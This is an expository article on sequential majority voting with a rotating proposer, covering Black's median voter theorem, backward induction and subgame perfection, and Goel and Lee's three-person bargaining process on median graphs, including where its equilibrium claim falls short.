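# Sequential majority voting with a rotating proposer

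## Motions, majority votes and the median voter

In sequential majority voting, a group reaches one decision through a series of votes, each between two options. A member puts forward a motion, everyone votes, and the winning option either becomes the group's decision or faces another motion. Legislatures amend bills this way, and committees often use it to work through drafts. Under a rotating proposer, the right to make the next motion passes from member to member, for example by lot or in a set order. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) studies a version for groups of three in which the member who has just lost a vote proposes next.

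The subject is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The main question is how much the final decision depends on what the members want, and how much on the rules about who may propose what and when.

### Three members and a number

Three members, A, B and C, have to agree on a number between 0 and 10, such as a budget in millions. A would most like 1, B would most like 4 and C would most like 9. These are their ideal points, and each member prefers numbers closer to their own. The standing decision, which much of the literature calls the status quo, is 6, and it stays in place until a motion beats it. A motion is whatever a proposer puts to the vote, either an alternative to the standing decision or a call to end the process.

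The distances settle how everyone votes on any pair of numbers:

| Distance to | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ideal point 1) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| B (ideal point 4) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| C (ideal point 9) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

In a pairwise majority vote, the option with more votes wins. In a vote between 9 and 6, A and B vote for 6 and C votes for 9, so 6 wins. In a vote between 4 and 6, A and B vote for 4, so 4 wins.

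Ties are the only problem for majority voting between two options, and other difficulties arise with three or more, as Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. Three members who all vote cannot split evenly, but a member can be indifferent. B, for example, is equally far from 2 and 6. A model therefore needs a convention for such cases. Miller describes two common ones for tied votes, which are to keep the status quo or to give the chair a casting vote. Gersbach and Valkanova (2026), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, instead resolve ties in favour of the new proposal.

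### Why the median beats everything else

A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. A group may not have one. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition that guarantees one exists, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*.

The condition is that preferences are single-peaked: each member has one favourite point on the line, and moving further from it in either direction always makes the outcome worse for them. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, gives public spending as an example: some people want a lot, some a little and some a moderate amount, but nobody likes both extremes better than the middle. Members who always prefer the point nearer their favourite, like A, B and C, meet the condition, but it also allows other preferences. A member whose favourite is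 4 could prefer 8 to 3, because the condition does not restrict comparisons between points on opposite sides of the favourite.

Black showed that with an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences, the median ideal point is the Condorcet winner. The proof here roughly follows Osborne's. Let *n* be the number of members, with *n* odd, and let *m* be the median ideal point.

1. Take any option *x* above *m*. A member whose ideal point is *m* or lower has to pass *m* on the way up to *x*, so that member prefers *m* to *x*.
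2. At least (*n* + 1)/2 members have ideal points at *m* or lower, because *m* is the middle one. That is a majority, so *m* beats *x*.
3. For an option below *m*, the same argument works with the members whose ideal points are *m* or higher.

Every other option loses to *m*, so *m* is the only Condorcet winner. With an even number of members, the two middle ideal points can tie, and a chair then has to choose between them.

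In the example the median is 4, which is B's ideal. A and B vote for it against any higher number, and B and C vote for it against any lower one. Because all three members judge by distance, the number nearer to 4 wins a vote between any two numbers. The midpoint between the two numbers divides the members into two camps, and B's camp always has at least two people.

The median also has the smallest total distance to the members' ideal points, 8 in the table, and this property matters once opinions no longer lie on a line. Moving the decision up from 4 brings it closer to C but just as much farther from both A and B. Goel and Lee define the median this way in general, and they prefer it to the average partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. If C's ideal point moved from 9 to 10, the average would rise from about 4.7 to 5, while the median would stay at 4.

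Osborne shows that a Condorcet winner also exists when preferences are single-peaked along the branches of a tree, and Goel and Lee study median graphs, a wider family of networks. But in ordinary space with two or more dimensions, there is almost never a Condorcet winner and majority preferences can cycle, as Grofman and Feld (1992) report in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*.

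Even on a line, Black's theorem leaves a large gap because it does not address where motions come from. Black had in mind a committee that compares each motion with every other and adopts the one that beats them all. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions," he wrote, in the passage transcribed under the heading *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*. Real committees compare only the few motions that members make. Of the three members here, only B wants 4 for its own sake, and a proposer who can keep 4 off the ballot may get a different result.

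### Voting with the next vote in mind

Black also assumed sincere voting, in which members vote for whichever of the two options they like better. This can be a mistake when more votes will follow. In sophisticated voting, a member looks ahead to the later votes and chooses the option that leads to the better final outcome.

Suppose the group has fixed a list of two votes in advance. The first is between 1 and 4, and the second is between the winner and 6. If everyone votes sincerely, A votes for 1 in the first vote and B and C vote for 4, so 4 advances to the second vote.

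To find the sophisticated votes, start from the end. There are two possible last votes:

- If 4 won the first vote, the last vote is 4 against 6. A and B vote for 4, and the final decision is 4.
- If 1 won the first vote, the last vote is 1 against 6. B is 3 away from 1 but only 2 away from 6, so B joins C, and the final decision is 6.

The first ballot is between 1 and 4, but the effective choice is between 4 and 6, because 6 will be the final outcome if 1 wins. A therefore votes for 4, even though 1 is A's ideal point. C votes for 1 to get 6, even though 1 is the option on the ballot further from C's ideal point. B votes for 4. The result is again two to one for 4, but A and C have swapped votes.

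This method, backward induction, solves the last vote, replaces it with its result, and repeats with the vote before. Osborne proves that when an odd number of members with strict preferences (no indifference) work through a fixed series of two-way votes, and the Condorcet winner is among the possible outcomes, sophisticated voting always selects it, whatever the order of the votes. This is why 4 won both times. Members choose the Condorcet winner in any last vote that includes it, so an earlier vote that can lead there is also a vote on the Condorcet winner, and the same reasoning applies back to the first vote. If there is no Condorcet winner, the order does matter, and whoever sets it has real power over the outcome.

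### Threats that nobody would carry out

Backward induction starts from the last vote, but some of the procedures in this field have no last vote. Equilibrium in strategies is a more general idea that applies to these too. A strategy is one member's complete plan for what to do at every point the game could reach. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no member can gain by switching to a different plan while the others keep to theirs.

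Nash equilibrium turns out to be too permissive, because it allows threats that a voter would not carry out. In the same two votes, B could threaten to back 1 against 6 in the second vote if 1 wins the first. C then has a reason to vote for 4 in the first vote, because if 1 won, it would also become the final decision, the worst of the three for C. A votes for 1, B and C vote for 4, and 4 beats 6. Nobody can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But B would not carry out the threat. If the group did face 1 against 6, A and C would split, B's vote would decide, and B prefers 6.

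A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out because it requires that no member can gain by departing from their plan at any point of the game, including points that the plans never reach. Here B must therefore vote for 6 in the second vote if 1 gets that far, so C's best first vote is for 1, as backward induction showed. Hummel (2005) notes in *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas* that in finite games with perfect information, backward induction finds every subgame perfect equilibrium that does not involve randomising.

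Simultaneous ballots also allow equilibria in which members vote against their own preferences. Suppose all three members vote for 6 over 4. A and B both prefer 4, but neither can change a three-to-nothing result alone, so neither gains by switching. Osborne shows that with three or more voters, such equilibria can support any alternative, even under subgame perfection. He therefore excludes weakly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Gersbach and Valkanova, whose electorate is so large that no single vote affects the result, assume that each member votes as if his or her own ballot were decisive. Under either approach, A and B vote for 4.

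Osborne notes that in a game with finitely many players that always ends within a finite number of moves, it is enough to verify a proposed equilibrium by checking that no player gains by changing a single action and then returning to the proposed strategy. Goel and Lee's process could in principle go on forever, so their proof has to use a different method.

### Four rules that differ between procedures

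Grofman and Feld compare sequential voting to the children's game King of the Hill. The group votes between the current option and a challenger, and the winner faces the next challenger. The comparison is apt, but most of what matters to a proposer depends on four rules it leaves out.

| Procedure | Who proposes | If the motion fails | If the motion passes | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
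| One vote under a closed rule (Grofman and Feld) | One agenda setter | The fallback applies | It is final | The single vote |
| Three-person process (Goel and Lee) | A random member, then whoever lost the last vote | The standing decision stays | It becomes the standing decision, open to challenge | A majority accepts a motion to end |
| Random proposers, set number of rounds (Gersbach and Valkanova) | A random member each round | The standing decision stays | It becomes the standing decision, open to challenge | The last round |
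| Bargaining until agreement (Osborne) | A random member each round | A new proposer tries | It is final | The first motion to pass |
| Repeated bargaining (Osborne) | A random member each period | The previous period's decision applies again | It applies for one period and is the fallback for the next | Nothing; the process repeats |

The first rule determines who proposes. An agenda setter is a member who alone decides which motions come to a vote, and rotation ends that monopoly. It matters whether members can foresee whose turn is next, because if A knows that C will propose next, A has to consider how C will respond.

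How a member votes on a motion also depends on what follows a rejection. The fallback is the outcome if a motion fails and the group decides nothing further. Suppose A moves 3 and the fallback is 6. If a rejection ends the process, B compares 3 with 6. If someone else then gets to propose, B compares 3 with what the rest of the process is likely to bring, which economists call B's continuation value. Depending on who proposes next, B might reject a motion that B much prefers to 6.

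The outcome also depends on whether the group can reopen a motion it has passed. Suppose it has voted to move from 6 to 3. If that vote is final, A keeps its full gain. If not, C can propose 4.5, which B and C both prefer to 3, and A loses half its gain.

The last rule determines when the process ends. If the number of rounds is fixed, the final proposer doesn't have to worry about a countermotion. If the process instead runs until a majority (two of the three members) agrees to stop, no motion is final before then.

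## The three-person process in which the outvoted member proposes next

Only a majority vote can end Goel and Lee's process, so the members have to judge for themselves whether a better motion is still available. Goel and Lee propose a precise strategy for judging this.

### The rules

1. Chance picks two of the three members. The ideal point of one becomes the standing decision, and the other becomes the first proposer.
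2. The proposer either names an alternative to the standing decision or moves to end the process.
3. All three members vote at the same time, for or against the motion.
4. An alternative that gets at least two votes becomes the standing decision. If it gets fewer, the standing decision stays.
5. If one member was outvoted, that member proposes next. After a unanimous vote the proposer keeps the turn.
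6. If a motion to end gets at least two votes, the standing decision is final. Otherwise the group goes back to step 2.

Step 5 works because at most one member of a group of three can be outvoted. In a group of five, two members could be outvoted at once, so the rule would also have to specify which of them proposes next.

If a proposer votes for their own motion and it fails, the other two must both have voted against it, so the proposer is the outvoted member and proposes again. As long as proposers support their own motions, the turn moves only when a motion passes over another member's objection.

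The three members belong to a larger crowd, and a proposer may name the opinion of anyone in it. A crowd of *n* people gives *n* + 1 possible motions, including the motion to end. In the examples below, every point on the line or grid is somebody's opinion, so a proposer can name any point.

In *Large-Scale Decision-Making via Small Group Interactions*, an earlier version of the work, Goel and Lee had the members propose in a fixed order and capped the number of rounds. If the rounds ran out, the standing decision won. In a second variant, two members took turns proposing and the third alone accepted or rejected. That process ended with the first rejection, or when a proposer passed.

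### Shortest paths and medians

The process requires a definition of what lies between two opinions, so Goel and Lee represent opinions as points in a network, with links between neighbouring points. The distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and each member prefers points closer to their own.

A grid, unlike a line, can have many shortest paths between two points. Going from (3,6) to (1,1) takes seven steps, two to the left and five down, in any order. Every point in the rectangle between those two corners is therefore on some shortest path.

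In a median graph, any three points have exactly one median, a point that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. On a line it is the middle point, and on a tree it is the junction where the paths between the three points meet. On a grid, each coordinate of the median is the middle value of the three points' corresponding coordinates.

As on the line, the median has the smallest total distance to the three members. For any point *p* and any two members *x* and *y*, the distance from *x* to *p* plus the distance from *p* to *y* is at least the distance from *x* to *y*. Adding this inequality over the three pairs counts each member's distance to *p* twice, so the total distance to *p* is at least half the sum of the distances between the members. It equals half that sum only if *p* is on a shortest path between every pair.

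### Bargaining points and truthful bargaining

Given a standing decision *w*, a member's preferred points are the points on a shortest path from *w* to that member's ideal point, excluding *w*. A bargaining point is a preferred point that the member shares with at least one of the other two. It moves the decision directly towards the ideal points of the members who share it, so it has at least two votes. The member's best bargaining point is the one closest to their ideal point.

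The table gives the same definitions in Goel and Lee's symbols, but puts their subscripts in brackets and omits the round number. The members are *u*, *u*′ and *u*″, and *d* is distance.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Points on shortest paths between *x* and *y* | I(x, y) = {v : d(x, v) + d(v, y) = d(x, y)} |
| Median of *x*, *y* and *z* | m(x, y, z), the only point in I(x, y) ∩ I(x, z) ∩ I(y, z) |
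| Preferred points of *u* | P(u) = I(u, w) ∖ {w} |
| Bargaining points of *u* | B(u) = (P(u) ∩ P(u′)) ∪ (P(u) ∩ P(u″)) |
| Best bargaining point of *u* | the point b in B(u) with the smallest d(b, u) |

Truthful bargaining is a strategy with three parts:

- When voting on an alternative, vote for whichever of it and the standing decision is closer to your ideal point.
- When proposing, name your best bargaining point if you have one. If you have none, move to end.
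- When voting on a motion to end, accept it if you have no bargaining points and reject it if you have any.

The strategy does not depend on anything earlier in the process. Goel and Lee's main definition allows a member to break ties either way, while the formal version in their appendix requires an indifferent member to vote for the standing decision.

Each member has to know roughly where the other two stand, because a bargaining point depends on another member's ideal point as well as their own. Goel and Lee acknowledge that people would need time to learn this, but they leave that stage out of the model.

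In the earlier example, A, B and C want 1, 4 and 9, the standing decision is 6, and A proposes. We count distance in whole steps. A's preferred points are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, B's are 5 and 4, and C's are 7, 8 and 9. A shares 5 and 4 with B and none with C, so those two are A's bargaining points. A proposes 4 because it is closer to 1. A and B vote for it, C votes against, and 4 becomes the standing decision.

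C was outvoted and proposes next. Compared with 4, A prefers 3, 2 and 1, C prefers 5 through 9, and B prefers no other point. No two members share a preferred point, so C has no bargaining point and moves to end the process. A and B have none either, so all three accept 4 as the final decision.

B would rather have 3 than 6, but 3 is not one of B's "preferred points" because it lies beyond B's ideal point. So A does not propose 3 under truthful bargaining, although 3 would beat 6 and is closer to A than 4 is. If A did propose 3, C would propose next and could win with 4.

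### The same process on a grid

On a line, the median is always the ideal point of one of the three members, but on a grid it may not be. Goel and Lee use the example of choosing an ice cream, with sweetness on one axis and fat content on the other. Suppose D wants (1,1), E wants (5,2) and F wants (3,6). F's ideal point is the standing decision, and D proposes first.

D's preferred points fill the rectangle between (3,6) and (1,1), and E's fill the rectangle between (3,6) and (5,2), both excluding (3,6). The rectangles overlap only at (3,5), (3,4), (3,3) and (3,2). F already has the standing decision and has no preferred points, so these four are D's only bargaining points. D proposes the closest one, (3,2), which is three steps away.

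| Distance to | (3,6) | (3,2) | Vote on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, at (1,1) | 7 | 3 | For |
| E, at (5,2) | 6 | 2 | For |
| F, at (3,6) | 0 | 4 | Against |
| Total | 13 | 9 | Passes |

F proposes next. From (3,2), D wants to move left or down, E right, and F up, so no two of them share a preferred point. F proposes stopping there, and everyone accepts. The group has settled on the median, which was nobody's first choice.

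This result depends on counting distance in steps. If the three members judged by straight-line distance, D and E would both prefer (3.1, 1.6) to (3, 2), so the median would lose. In steps, (3.1, 1.6) is closer to D but further from E and F, so it loses two votes to one. Goel and Lee note in the earlier version that a median exists in this setting even if the coordinates can be any real numbers.

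A procedure for two people reaches the same point. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017), two people bargain over a replacement for a fixed disagreement alternative, the fallback if they fail to agree. They choose the point that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback, a standard solution in bargaining theory due to John Nash. If D and E bargain with (3,6) as the fallback, (3,2) brings each of them four steps closer, for a product of 16. The point (4,1) gives the same product, but the model breaks ties by choosing the point nearer the fallback, here (3,2). The same result holds on any median graph. Moving from the fallback to the median brings both people closer by the same amount, and no other point has a larger combined gain, because the median is on a shortest path between the two people.

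*Triadic Consensus* (2012), also by Goel and Lee, uses a much simpler vote in which each member votes for one of the other two, and a member with two votes wins. For A, B and C on the line, this picks B, the median. It does less well on the grid, where D and F both vote for E, so the winner is (5,2), with a total distance of 11 instead of 9. Each member only has to compare two opinions, but the group can never choose a compromise that none of the three holds.

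### Why the starting position does not matter

The rules allow six starts, because any of the three ideal points can be the standing decision and either of the other two members can propose first. On the grid, all six lead to the same motion:

| Standing decision | First proposer | Bargaining points | Motion | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's (1,1) | E or F | (2,1), (3,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) | (3,2) | D |
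| E's (5,2) | D or F | (4,2), (3,2) | (3,2) | E |
| F's (3,6) | D or E | (3,5), (3,4), (3,3), (3,2) | (3,2) | F |

Goel and Lee prove in a series of lemmas that this happens on every median graph. Let *x*'s ideal point be the standing decision, let *y* propose, and let *z* be the third member. Let *m* be the median of their three ideal points, and suppose first that *m* is not the standing decision.

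1. Since *x* already has their ideal point, *x* has no preferred points. So *y* can share bargaining points only with *z*.
2. The points on shortest paths from *x* to both *y* and *z* are exactly the points on shortest paths from *x* to *m*. These, apart from *x* itself, are *y*'s bargaining points.
3. From any of those points, a shortest path to *y* runs through *m*. So *m* is the closest of them to *y*, and *y* proposes it.
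4. The median is on a shortest path from *x* to *y* and on one from *x* to *z*, so it is strictly closer to both than the standing decision is. Both vote for it, and only *x* votes against.
5. Now *x* proposes with *m* standing. If two members shared a preferred point at this stage, moving there would shorten both of their distances. Those distances already add up to the shortest path between the two members, so this is impossible. Nobody has a bargaining point, *x* moves to end, and all three accept.

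The argument is the same if *y* and *z* are exchanged, so it does not matter which of them proposes first. The process takes two votes.

If *x*'s ideal point is the median, the first proposer moves to end the process at once, and the others agree. Goel and Lee's proof of the main lemma omits this case, but a later lemma covers it by showing that nobody has a bargaining point when the current point is the median, for the reason given in the last step. With A, B and C on the line, this happens whenever the starting point is B's ideal point, 4.

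The guarantee covers only these starts. The earlier example with 6 standing is not one of them, because 6 is nobody's ideal point. That example went well because A proposed. If C had proposed instead, C would have moved to end, having no bargaining point at 6. A and B, who have bargaining points, would have refused. C, as the outvoted member, would then have proposed again and made the same motion, so the process would never have finished. Members who follow truthful bargaining from a permitted start never enter this loop, because their first successful motion is the median.

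More generally, a member has no bargaining points exactly when the standing decision lies on a shortest path between that member and the median. For example, C has none when the standing decision is 6, because 6 lies between C's position at 9 and the median at 4.

### Which networks always have a Condorcet winner

Goel and Lee's Theorem 6.2 supports their choice of median graphs. If all links in a network have the same length and run in both directions, then every group of three members in the network has a Condorcet winner if and only if the network is a median graph. The winner is then the median of the three members.

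One half of the proof starts from a median graph. Let *m* be the median of *x*, *y* and *z*, and let *q* be any other point. Because *m* is the only point on shortest paths between all three pairs, *q* must be off the shortest paths for at least one pair, say *x* and *y*. Their combined distance to *q* is then greater than to *m*, so at least one of them, say *x*, is closer to *m*. If neither *y* nor *z* is closer to *q*, *m* wins. If one of them is closer to *q*, the other must be closer to *m*, because no point has a smaller combined distance to *y* and *z* than *m* does, and *m* wins by two votes to one.

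The other half shows that a Condorcet winner *c* must be on a shortest path between every pair. Suppose *c* is not on a shortest path between *x* and *y*. Since *y* votes for *y*'s own ideal point over *c*, both *x* and *z* must vote for *c*, so *c* is closer to *x* than *y* is. Some point *p* on a shortest path from *x* to *y* is therefore exactly as far from *x* as *c* is. Between *p* and *c*, *x* is indifferent and *y* prefers *p*, so even with *z*'s vote *c* can only tie and is not a Condorcet winner.

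There also cannot be two points that each lie on shortest paths between all three pairs of members. The distances between the members determine how far such a point is from each of them, so every member would be indifferent between the two points, and neither would beat the other.

Networks that are not median graphs can fail in either way. Suppose a network is a triangle with one member at each corner. In a vote between any two corners, the members at those corners cancel out and the third is indifferent, so neither corner wins. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015) point out in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* that no median graph contains a triangle. A network can also offer too many compromises. If three members are not directly linked to each other but are all linked to the same two points, those two points tie.

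### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires members to judge by distance. *Condorcet winners on median spaces* (Buechel, 2013) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using a square with corners *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where *a* is opposite *d*. One member wants *a*, one wants *b* and one wants *c*, so the median is *a*. If only distance counts, the members at *b* and *c* are indifferent between *a* and *d*, and *a* beats *d* by one vote to none. This satisfies Goel and Lee's formal definition of a Condorcet winner, which compares the number of members closer to each option, although elsewhere they describe the winner as getting two of the three votes.

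Buechel lets both indifferent members prefer *d* to *a*. Their preferences are still single-peaked along every shortest path from their favourite, but *d* now beats *a* by two to one. Since *b* beats *d* and *a* beats *b*, there is no Condorcet winner. Truthful bargaining would still stop at *a*, because *d* is not on a shortest path from *a* to either of the members who want it. Buechel proves that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner only on trees, which include lines. On a grid, the result therefore depends on the assumption that people judge by distance. Buechel considers this assumption highly questionable for policies, since two people with the same moderate position may well disagree about which extreme is worse.

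A similar result holds when members have rankings instead of ideal points. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015) defines a ranking as between two others if it agrees with them on every comparison on which they agree with each other. Three rankings have a median in this sense exactly when their majority preferences do not cycle, and the median is then the majority ranking. For example, *abc*, *acb* and *bac* have the median *abc*, whereas *abc*, *bca* and *cab* have no median because majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

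Larger groups can lack a Condorcet winner even when everyone judges by distance on a median graph. Suppose five members answer three yes-or-no questions, and the distance between two positions is the number of answers on which they differ. The possible positions form the corners of a cube, which is a median graph. Three members each want no on a different question and yes on the other two. The remaining two members want no on everything. Each question has a majority for no, so the median is all no. But the first three members are each one answer away from all yes and two away from all no, so all yes beats all no by three votes to two. Buechel proves that only the median can be a Condorcet winner, so this group has none. For larger groups, earlier work that Buechel cites shows that one always exists on median graphs that contain no such cube.

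Clearwater and colleagues prove that majority preferences never cycle on any median graph, including a cube, under a different condition. They require that if two members both prefer one option to another, everyone on a shortest path between them does too. Preferences based on distance violate this condition in the cube. Members who want yes, yes, no and yes, no, yes both prefer yes, yes, yes to no, no, no. A member who wants yes, no, no is on a shortest path between them but has the opposite preference.

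## Why truthful bargaining is an equilibrium, and where it fails

Three members who all bargain truthfully finish at their median from any permitted start. Goel and Lee's Theorem 7.3 states that truthful bargaining is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by switching alone to another plan, such as a greedier motion, a false vote or a refusal to stop. The theorem covers a series of groups drawn from a crowd, but the central step of its proof concerns a single group.

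A member's utility is minus the distance between their ideal point and the final decision. If the process never ends, everyone's utility is minus infinity.

### The proof for a single group

Suppose *x* departs from truthful bargaining in any way, while *y* and *z* keep to it. Let *m* be the median, and suppose the process ends with decision *w*.

1. A motion to end needs two votes, so at least one of *y* and *z* accepted it. Call that member *y*.
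2. A truthful bargainer accepts only when they have no bargaining points. For *y*, this means that *w* lies on a shortest path between *y* and *m*.
3. The median lies on a shortest path between *x* and *y*. A shortest route from *x* to *y* can therefore go through *m* first and *w* second, which puts *m* on a shortest path from *x* to *w*.
4. So d(x, w) = d(x, m) + d(m, w), and *w* is at least as far from *x* as *m* is.

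This is Lemma I.8 in the paper. Whatever *x* does, the process either never ends or ends at an outcome that *x* likes no better than the median.

In the running example, A, B and C want 1, 4 and 9. If only C departs from truthful bargaining, A will agree to stop only at a number from 1 to 4, and B only at 4. C needs one of them to agree, so C cannot finish above 4. If only A departs, B will agree to stop only at 4, and C only at a number from 4 to 9, so A cannot finish below 4. B has no reason to depart because B already gets 4.

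The four steps don't depend on how *y* and *z* vote on alternatives or what they propose. The protection comes entirely from their refusal to stop too early. Distance also has a limited role, because *x* only has to dislike moving past *m* on the way to *w*. Goel and Lee note that their results extend to single-peaked preferences in general.

### What happens to a greedy motion

Suppose 6 stands and A makes the next motion, proposing 3 instead of the 4 that truthful bargaining calls for.

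| Motion | Proposer | For | Against | Standing decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A, B | C | 3 |
| 4 | C | B, C | A | 4 |
| End | A | A, B, C | Nobody | 4, final |

A's gain lasts for one vote. C loses that vote, becomes the proposer and looks for a partner. At 3, B and C both want to move up, and the furthest they can go together is 4. A therefore ends up with the same number after one extra vote.

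B and C would both refuse to end at 3, so A cannot make the gain final. If A had remained the proposer after winning, their refusal would only have produced a deadlock. Instead the turn passes to C, who dislikes 3 and can propose a move away from it.

### A motion that stops short

Asking for too little causes more trouble than asking for too much. Suppose the standing decision starts at C's ideal point, 9, which is allowed, and A proposes first. A and B together can pass any number from 0 to 8. Whichever number they pass, C votes against it, loses and becomes the next proposer.

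| A's first motion | C's next motion | Result if everyone bargains truthfully from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 4 | Ends at 4 |
| 4 | End | Ends at 4 |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 | End | Never ends |

In the last row, C has no bargaining point, so the group enters the same loop as in the earlier example with 6 standing. C keeps moving to end, and A and B keep refusing.

None of this helps A, so it does not undermine the four-step proof, but it does contradict the claim of subgame perfection. Suppose 6 is the standing proposal and it is C's turn to propose. If all three bargain truthfully from there, C's utility is minus infinity. If C instead proposes 4, A and B vote for it, everyone then agrees to stop, and C's utility is −5. C therefore gains by departing from truthful bargaining, which subgame perfection rules out even at points the members would not normally reach.

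The proof does not cover this case because it compares the result for a member who departs from truthful bargaining with the median, assuming that truthful bargaining would have led there. Goel and Lee's Lemma I.1 establishes this only for a group's opening position. For one group, then, their argument shows only the weaker result that truthful bargaining is a Nash equilibrium from every permitted start.

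A different strategy fills the gap. Goel and Lee gave it in the earlier version of their work, for the variant with fixed turns and a limited number of rounds:

- When proposing, name the median unless it already stands. If it stands, move to end.
- When voting between alternatives, vote for the median if it is one of them, and sincerely otherwise.
- Accept a motion to end only if the median stands.

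This strategy also works in the later process. From any point, members who follow it adopt the median and stop. If one member deviates, the other two will agree to end only at the median, so the deviating member gets either the median or a process that never ends. The median is therefore the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium, although truthful bargaining as defined is not that equilibrium.

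### Any number can be an equilibrium outcome

The last argument does not depend on the median being a good compromise. Suppose "10" replaces "the median" in all three instructions, so that everyone proposes 10, votes for 10 and refuses to stop anywhere else. A member who deviates alone cannot make the group finish at another number, so this is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, even though all three members prefer 9 to 10.

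This is possible because the members vote simultaneously, as in the earlier vote between 4 and 6. If each member expects the other two to hold out for 10, no voter is pivotal, meaning able to change the result alone. Theorem 7.3 is a claim that one equilibrium exists, and it gives no reason to expect a group to end up in it.

The same difficulty affects a simpler game, in which a randomly chosen proposer makes a motion each round and the first motion to win a majority is final. Osborne (2025), in *Bargaining*, shows that every alternative is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium there. Excluding weakly dominated votes brings the outcome close to the median if members see only the result of each vote, are patient enough and have single-peaked preferences on a line. If members can see how each person voted, most alternatives remain possible even with this exclusion.

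Secret voting is not an available remedy in Goel and Lee's process, because the next proposer is the person who lost the last vote, so everyone can work out who voted which way. Osborne's results are about a different game and do not settle what would happen in this one.

Another remedy is to have members vote one after another, with each seeing the earlier votes. Cho and Duggan (2007) study a similar game with this rule in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*. They prove that, as the members become very patient, the motions that can pass in any pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium (one where members do not randomise) all converge on the median. Some delay is possible, but it makes almost no difference to anyone's payoff.

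This result is much stronger than the existence of one good equilibrium, and it allows a rule similar to Goel and Lee's. The chance of proposing next may depend on the last motion and on who voted against it. But every member must always keep some minimum chance, so the outvoted member can be very likely, but not certain, to propose next. Cho and Duggan also assume that each further step away from a member's ideal point hurts more than the one before. Plain distance, as used for A, B and C, does not meet this condition.

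### How one member can block the end

The minimum chance matters because a member of Goel and Lee's group can keep the floor indefinitely. Suppose the standing proposal is 4 and C has the floor. C can propose 9, lose the vote to A and B, and propose again as many times as C likes.

A and B cannot avoid this by voting strategically. One of them could deliberately vote for 9, so that the other is outvoted and becomes the next proposer. That proposer could bring back 4, but C would vote against it, so A and B would both have to vote for it, and C would be the outvoted member again. As long as C keeps voting against 4, C becomes the proposer each time 4 wins. Only the proposer can move to end, so A and B can keep 4 in place but cannot make it final.

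Goel and Lee deal with this entirely by assigning endless bargaining a utility of minus infinity. C would rather accept 4 than bargain forever, so C moves to end. This assumption about members' preferences is reasonable for some groups, but the voting rules do nothing to ensure it holds. Suppose the group loses its money if it never agrees, and C minds this only as much as a decision 4 steps from C's ideal point. The median is 5 steps away, so C prefers permanent deadlock and can impose it on the other two.

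In Cho and Duggan's model, the status quo stays in force if disagreement never ends. A similar assumption would be enough here to deter a lone staller on the line, at least from a permitted start. If C blocks the end of bargaining at 4, then 4 stays in force and C gains nothing. To profit, C would need the floor while a higher number stands, and A and B never allow that if they bargain truthfully. Whenever a higher number stands and one of them has the floor, they replace it with 4. If C wins a vote for a number above 4, B must have supported it, so the floor goes to A.

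The situation changes if A or B has made a timid motion. Suppose 6 stands and C, who has the floor, moves to end. C then needs only one more vote to finish at 6, which C prefers to the median.

Let every further vote cost A and B half a step of distance each, and let it cost C a tenth of a step. There are at least two ways for this to end:

- **C gives in.** A and B refuse to stop at 6, and C expects them to go on refusing, so C proposes 4. Refusing is worthwhile for B, who gains 2 steps from the move to 4 and pays 1 for the two extra votes.
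- **B gives in.** C moves to end every time, and B expects this to continue, so B accepts 6 at once. Holding out for another round would cost B half a step and change nothing.

Both patterns are stable, since each side's plan is the best reply to the other's. C loses less from each delay than B does, which does not determine which pattern occurs but does make C's threat easier to believe. The difference between 4 and 6 is worth 2 steps to both B and C, and delay cancels it after four votes for B but only after twenty for C. Valuing an endless process at minus infinity does not protect B, because that outcome is equally bad for C.

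C's position is weaker when 4 stands. If C proposes 6 and only B gives in, the floor goes to A, who can propose 4 again, so C has to get both A and B to give in. A group that goes straight to the median is therefore safer from a patient member than one that approaches it in small steps.

Cho and Duggan allow members to differ in patience, provided that no member's discount factor approaches one much faster than the others'. A discount factor is the weight a member gives to the next period compared with the present one.

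Bargaining theorists usually associate hold-ups like this with unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) study a model in which members first announce that they will reject anything below a certain share, and each announcement binds with some probability. In their model, an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule short of unanimity. Goel and Lee's process uses majority votes throughout, but its rule about the next proposer gives a lone objector a power over the ending that one member normally lacks under majority voting.

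### Two members acting together

In a Nash equilibrium, no member can gain by changing their plan alone, and in a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of members can all gain by changing their plans together either.

Truthful bargaining from a permitted start also passes this test. The median beats every other point in a majority vote, so if two members together bring about a different decision, at least one of them does not gain. Goel and Lee use this argument in the earlier version, for the variant with fixed turns and a cap on rounds. They also show, conversely, that every strong Nash equilibrium of that variant ends at the median, because otherwise two members would prefer the median and could switch to proposing it and voting for it.

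The converse relies on the fixed turns. In the later process, two members may want to finish at 4 while C has the floor and will not move to end. A cap on rounds would not solve the problem by itself. If 6 were standing and C had the floor, C could make losing motions until the rounds ran out, and 6 would win. The cap works in the earlier variant because the turn passes regardless of who lost the last vote.

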